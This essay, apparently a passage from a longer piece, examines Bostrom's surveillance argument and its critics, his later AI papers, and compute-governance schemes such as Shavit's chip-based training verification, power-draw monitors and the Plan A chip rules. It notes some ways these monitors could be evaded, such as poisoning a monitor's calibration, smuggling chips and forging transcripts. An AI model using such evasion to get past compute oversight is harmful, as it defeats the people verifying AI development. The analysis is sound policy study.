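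Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp used Bostrom's paper as a test case in *Democratising Risk* (2021), their critique of research on human extinction. They wrote that it "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems" and that an authoritarian state might take over such systems. Defenders called this misleading because it left out Bostrom's caveats. Others replied that the paper's effect on readers mattered more than his intentions. Bostrom had published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications at the top, and had promoted the idea in a magazine article, a TED talk and interviews.

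Cremer and Kemp's wording turns a conditional claim into an unconditional one, but the policy box in Bostrom's paper helps explain why. In it, Bostrom tells policymakers that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The box also lists narrower measures but mentions none of the dangers of surveillance. An official who read only the box would miss the qualifications on which Bostrom's defenders rely.

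Bostrom had already answered the charge in late April 2019, before the journal published the final version. In *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell quoted him as saying that "this paper doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it identified what a general capacity to survive a black ball would require, and that surveillance and global governance had "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". This is a fair account of the logic, but the qualifier "exactly" is needed, because he does argue that mass surveillance has more in its favour than people had noticed.

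### Where AI fits

In Bostrom's panopticon, AI is a tool for monitoring the camera feeds. He says much less about AI as a danger. He lists it among technologies that might give states strong incentives to attack. In a footnote, he also describes a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take more risk. Bostrom classes this as a Type-2a problem, which concerns the incentives of powerful actors.

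The freedom tag is a remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom doubts that watching citizens would help much with Type-2a vulnerabilities. It might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it equally plausible that stronger domestic control would make conflict between states worse. He notes that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

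Bostrom's remedy for Type-2a is global governance. In the nuclear example, a world authority would order every state to disarm and would inspect them with "whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary", or might keep nuclear weapons of its own. Critics who present the freedom tag as Bostrom's plan for controlling AI are therefore applying it to the wrong danger, at least while training a dangerous AI remains too expensive for individuals. Their claims about world government are better supported, because he does think that reliably solving this kind of problem would require a body able to overrule states.

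### Would surveillance create more attackers?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply due to appear in the same journal, *Global Policy*, Ćirković questions whether a panopticon would make the world safer even by Bostrom's own standard. He argues that totalitarianism creates many of the people who would want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Surveillance could then escalate, because more control would radicalize more people and governments would respond with still more control.

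The mechanism is plausible, but the main evidence for it comes from a novel, and real cases are mixed. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, said that Egyptian jailers had tortured him, while the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, developed in democratic Japan. Bostrom's reasoning about motives also limits the objection. If halving the number of attackers reduces the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling the number should increase the risk by about as little. Surveillance would defeat its own purpose only if it much more than doubled the number of attackers or did not reliably stop them.

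Ćirković would rather reduce the number of extremists and map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could leave the black balls in the urn. A good map would help, but it would also show would-be attackers where to look, the same problem Szilard faced. Ćirković defends Bostrom against critics who read him as wanting totalitarianism.

### Would faster progress be safer?

Maxwell Tabarrok goes further in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), arguing that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. He expects most dangerous inventions to have an antidote that could also be invented, such as a cheap vaccine for an engineered virus. If so, developing technologies faster and several at a time makes it more likely that the antidote arrives before the danger or soon after it.

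Defenders of Bostrom replied that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may need to release a virus only once, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people, and inventing it faster does little to speed up its distribution. They also argued that a danger that cheap and widely used vaccines could contain would not be a black ball in Bostrom's sense, because it would not devastate civilization by default. This last reply relies partly on Bostrom's definition, and it leaves open how often real technologies would meet that definition.

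Tabarrok's argument about government is stronger. A state charged with suppressing dangerous technology would first have to stay in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, block inventions that might strengthen rivals and develop weapons for itself. A government that can solve a problem also won't necessarily do so. Many governments could end wasteful farm subsidies but keep them because a small, well-organised group benefits. Bostrom proposes safeguards against misuse of the camera feeds, but he does not explain what would keep a world authority focused on preventing catastrophe. He mentions only in passing that it might drift away from the public interest.

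### Thiel's reading

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, makes the charge in religious terms. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that in lectures that year he named Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist", who "argue for world government to stop science". Thiel expects the Antichrist to gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. He knew of Bostrom's argument from at least one earlier interview, in which the host read him a reworded sentence from the 2019 paper about the need for "effective global governance", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II*.

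Thiel is partly right about world government, since Bostrom offers a reason for it, but wrong about science. Bostrom rejects a general halt to research and says that preventive policing and global governance together would make it "safe to continue scientific and technological development". People would give up privacy and national independence partly so that science could go on, which is nearly the reverse of Thiel's version.

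### Bostrom's recent proposals for AI

Bostrom's recent papers on AI contain nothing like the panopticon. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) considers leaving artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work) to companies with shareholders around the world. Governments would set the rules, and international agreements could add to them. In a preamble, Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo" and said he did not hold it with great conviction.

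A year later he argued against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people now alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average, which medicine developed by a superintelligence might extend to 1,400. Launching one immediately then gives them a longer expected lifespan than never launching it if the probability *x* that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, since (1 − *x*) × 1,400 must exceed 40. When he allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, he often favours what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", with a short pause once the technology is nearly ready.

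In that paper, Bostrom treats surveillance mostly as a danger. He warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and push the future in a more totalitarian direction, and that a tightly policed global ban might end in worldwide totalitarianism. The closest he comes to a monitoring scheme is a temporary halt to large training runs in the United States and China, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest AI centres are idle. He proposes no monitoring of private individuals.

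In 2019 Bostrom thought protection against devastation might justify some added risk of totalitarianism. He now gives that risk as one reason to be wary of long pauses in AI development. Contrary to the usual complaint, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom is arguing for speeding AI up, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

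## Compute governance: tracking chips and inspecting datacenters

Bostrom suggests that inspectors might confirm that the biggest AI centres are idle, which is a simple case of compute governance. An AI developer needs data, methods and compute. Anyone can copy data and methods, but compute requires chips that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power.

Alexander (2026) points out in *Introducing Plan A* that only a handful of companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan, can produce them. The biggest datacenters are also hard to hide. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives an upper limit on the FLOP their owner can have performed.

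Inspectors cannot tell from that maximum what the chips were computing. Training a model for criminal use takes the same hardware as training a useful one, and at most the code and data differ. Inspectors therefore need to learn something about the computation, but no company or government would hand its models and data to a rival's officials.

### Checking a training run without reading the data

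Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way round this problem. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme relies on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on hashes, short codes computed from a file. Nobody can work back from a hash to the file, but changing the file changes the hash. The scheme has five steps:

1. An international consortium keeps a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip, from the factory onwards, and updates it at every resale.
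2. At random moments, about every ten days in Shavit's example, software built into the chip copies the weights in its memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip stores its hash.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with its settings, its data in order and saved versions of the model. Inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript, so the developer cannot rewrite it later.
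4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. The developer loads the real transcript into a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster compares the transcript with the hashes, repeats a few short stretches of the training to see whether the results match, and tests whether the run obeyed the rules. Inspectors learn only whether it passed.

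Random sampling keeps the number of inspectors small. If a share *q* of all chips took part in a forbidden run, *n* random inspections would miss all of those chips with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A 90 per cent chance of catching at least one takes about 2.3/*q* inspections. Shavit imagines a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP completed within 30 days would occupy about 1,300 of them. Catching it would take about 232,000 inspections a year, allowing for chips that had not yet saved a copy. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

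All of this consists of inspecting facilities. Shavit leaves out gaming cards and would exempt the few individuals who buy datacenter chips. He accepts that the scheme cannot stop people from misusing small models, because enforcing rules against such misuse in hardware would mean policing citizens' own computers, which he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

The scheme protects developers' secrets better than their freedom. Shavit lists limits on the contents of training data among the rules it could enforce, with code for cyberattacks as his example. A government could use the same test to look for banned political writing. Inspectors would not need to read the data, since the cluster would report that the run had failed the test.

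### What engineers have not yet built

Shavit's design had unsolved problems. Nobody had a reliable way to detect a forged transcript, or to tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to go unmonitored. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features.

Later designs depend less on the chip itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps to record the data passing between chips, then checking random samples of those records on isolated computers. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

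*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that used only the electric current a GPU drew. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, fitted the monitor's statistical model to permitted work, and tested it on forbidden training, some of it disguised in five ways. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though a single alarm is very weak evidence for a rate. More seriously, an operator who secretly trained a model while the monitor was still learning to recognize permitted work could make it miss later training without any warning.

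How much inspectors need to know also depends on the policy. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that datacenters only run approved models and checking that training stays within limits. Checking training is arguably harder, but it is the only one of the two that lets some training continue. A milder rule that allows limited training may therefore require closer inspection than a total halt.

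In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects mutual monitoring technology to take one or two years to build. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* on 1 December 2026 that the tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down datacenters and relying on inspectors and satellites. That would be far more expensive, but inspectors can confirm that a building is switched off without knowing anything about its customers.

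Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would start by having AI companies report how they divide their compute between research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think basic audits would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. The public would see only totals, but Dean and Larsen's sample company log has a column for the user behind each job, including what appear to be customers' accounts. Companies presumably keep such records already, but a government auditor with full access to them could see who used an AI and how much.

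### Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and known as Plan A. It is a story in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction.

Alexander (2026) summarises the chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, buyers and datacenters would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Datacenters that train AI would have to enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Either the United States or China could halt the chips at any time, at first with crude switches and eventually through cryptographic software. After 2030, companies could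 no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Smuggling is one reason to doubt such precision. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips that probably reached China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries despite years of export controls. Even if the estimate is right, the missing 1.5 per cent would amount to 150,000 chips in a world with ten million H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three weeks at 40 per cent utilisation.

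Plan A therefore does not depend on preventing every forbidden run. The group calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage, and wants the deal to have achieved its purpose by then. Haldar's escalation, in which inspectors search ever more places for the last hidden machine, assumes that enforcement must be perfect, which Plan A does not require.

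### The "global panopticon" charge

Critics called the chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Alexander is not neutral, since some of his writing went into Plan A and he has recommended grants for verification technology. He replies that the rules resemble American controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Hardly anyone calls this a police state, though doctors and patients find it maddening.

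He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how tightly it is regulated. These estimates are rough, and in a footnote he gives his own figures as the 40th and 75th percentiles and those of a chip expert he consulted as the 20th and 95th.

The comparison helps him with factories but less with customers, because the pharmacy database monitors individual people. Plan A has no equivalent for people who buy laptops. The American law that regulates Xanax also bans cocaine for nearly all purposes, and Alexander himself says that enforcing the cocaine ban led to no-knock raids and street searches. Xanax comes mostly from licensed factories, while cocaine is easy to hide and comes from people who ignore the law. AI chips are currently much more like Xanax, since an H100 costs about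 $40,000 and training a leading model takes many thousands of them. If a few ordinary computers could do the same work, the comparison with cocaine would fit better.

Chip owners have a separate complaint, that they would no longer control hardware they paid for. Shavit notes precedents for such limits. Nvidia once restricted how well some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, and Apple lets iPhones run only programs it has approved. But people who disliked those limits could buy from another company. Under Plan A, every supplier's chips would have a switch that two governments could use, and one of those governments would be foreign to almost every owner. A hacker or an official who misused the switch could stop a hospital's software as easily as a forbidden training run.

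Alexander concedes that ending new open-weight models is "a genuine cost to freedom", but says it has nothing to do with surveillance, because nobody would search private computers for old ones. This makes Plan A much less intrusive than the Sanders–Casar bill, which bans possession. Still, a person who runs a model at home can keep the conversation private, while a company can read what its customers type. In an example Alexander gives, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user's messages. OpenAI banned the account, and the user later killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would require consumer AI services to keep no data, and privacy would depend heavily on that rule if home models fell far behind.

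### The falling threshold

Better training methods let developers reach the same result with less compute. One H100 running at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 7,900 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If training efficiency tripled every year, the same result would require about 33 chip-years after five years of improvement and about 1.2 chip-years after eight. At that point, sixteen H100s, the most that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would leave unmonitored, could achieve the result in about four weeks.

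Tripling is a reasonable assumption, though the current rate is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which makes training 2.8 times more efficient each year. Alexander says the price of using AI falls 98 per cent a year, but that figure is for running models, not training them, and also reflects cheaper chips.

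The result depends heavily on the yearly gain and on how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous:

| Training run at today's efficiency | Yearly gain | H100-years now | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 times | 7,900 | 250 | 31 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 times | 7,900 | 33 | 1.2 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 3 times | 7.9 million | 33,000 | 1,200 |

In eight years, governments could still look for datacenters if danger begins at 10²⁹ FLOP, but they would be looking for a few machines in an office if it begins at 10²⁶. Some efficiency gains may also appear only in very large runs, so small developers might not benefit fully.

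Inspectors could keep up with a falling compute threshold for a while. On Shavit's figures, catching a run of 10²⁶ FLOP among ten million H100s takes fewer than 8,000 inspections a year. If training efficiency tripled every year for five years, the same result would take 243 times less compute, and catching the run would take about 1.9 million inspections a year. That would require nearly 2,000 inspectors, which is a lot for an international agency but few compared with a national tax office. The greater difficulty is that many of the machines capable of such a run would not be in the directory.

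Alexander argues that phones and laptops are very poor substitutes for AI chips because they have slow connections and small memories. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could secretly use that many. If production of consumer devices were heading for about twice its current level, Plan A would cap it with tradable permits, which Alexander likens to a tax, or redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. He expects that point to come in the mid-2030s at present growth rates.

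Taxing or redesigning laptops would not involve watching their owners, so this fallback is better than the critics suggest. But the estimate applies to a frontier model at today's efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, then after five years matching today's frontier model would take 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of the same devices, or roughly two to four million if the world has nine billion. After eight years it would take about 70,000 to 140,000. The trigger Alexander describes is the number of devices, so it could miss a danger that came from better methods. Plan A would probably also spread those methods faster, because it makes companies publish their research, while the draft agreement would restrict the research.

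In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander concedes that once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, a deal that works without trust becomes impossible, and that stopping the trend towards that point entirely could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. He would rather complete the deal's work within a decade or two. But Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, say the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody learns to make superintelligence safe. In that case governments would eventually have to choose between letting the pause fail and controlling much smaller computers.

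David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, has proposed that the world stop making advanced AI chips. Inspectors would then watch a few factories and could largely ignore what datacenters compute. But the world would lose most of the benefits of future AI along with the danger, and developers would keep finding better methods that get more out of the chips already sold.

### Who would control the compute

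A system for controlling chips could give its operators great power even if it didn't involve inspecting private computers. As more of the economy runs on AI, operators who can halt chips will also be able to halt the newspapers, banks and opposition parties that depend on them. A government could acquire this power in order to prevent a catastrophe and keep it after the danger had passed.

Like Scher and colleagues, the AI Futures Project argues that an unregulated race could also concentrate power, by leaving a few people in command of superintelligence. Plan A is meant to prevent this by letting many companies catch up. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

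This would spread access to AI widely, but the United States and China would still decide how capable it could become. Alexander describes the other members as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He also worries that a less idealistic government might ban open-weight models and drop the duty to publish research, leaving only the part of the plan that concentrates power. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch announcement thought it more likely that the US government would take over the AI companies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that pursuing the plan would fail to achieve its creators' goals and would destroy things the critic values.

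Critics have stronger grounds for objecting to the plan's later stages than to its chip rules. Once AI was driving rapid growth, governments would confine AI-assisted industry to heavily monitored zones, so inspections would extend well beyond chips. Around 2040, if governments were very certain that their AIs shared human values, they would give the AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Elected governments would keep control of ordinary policy, but voters might be unable to take back the powers given to the AIs.

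Which danger is greater depends partly on how far ahead the winner of a race would be. If several companies stayed close together, competition would help keep power dispersed, which is part of Plan A's purpose, without a shared off switch. If one company could pull decisively ahead, leaving compute unregulated would not keep power dispersed, and two governments watching each other might be safer than one company or government acting alone.

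### Rules already in force

The United States already regulates AI chips in similar ways. According to Alexander, conditions introduced in January 2026 require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and ensure that those customers verify the identities of their own customers. Chipmakers must also certify the physical security of the sites that will house the chips and have an independent laboratory test the chips' performance. Customers must promise not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government. Another rule, in force since November, requires licences for advanced chips in datacenters that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, because these companies had been able to rent access abroad to chips they could not buy.

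These rules mostly monitor companies, but checks on cloud providers' customers can reach individuals too, much as banking rules do. Alexander says that, as far as he knows, none of the people who called Plan A a threat to freedom had commented on the January conditions. If he is right, some of them may object less to tracking chips than to Plan A's reason for tracking them. But their silence could still be consistent. The January conditions were part of a decision to sell certain chips to China, and they limit what a rival can buy, whereas Plan A would apply to American companies at home and let China switch off their chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends steps that could lead from the January conditions to Plan A. It says the government should track sales of US chips and use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.
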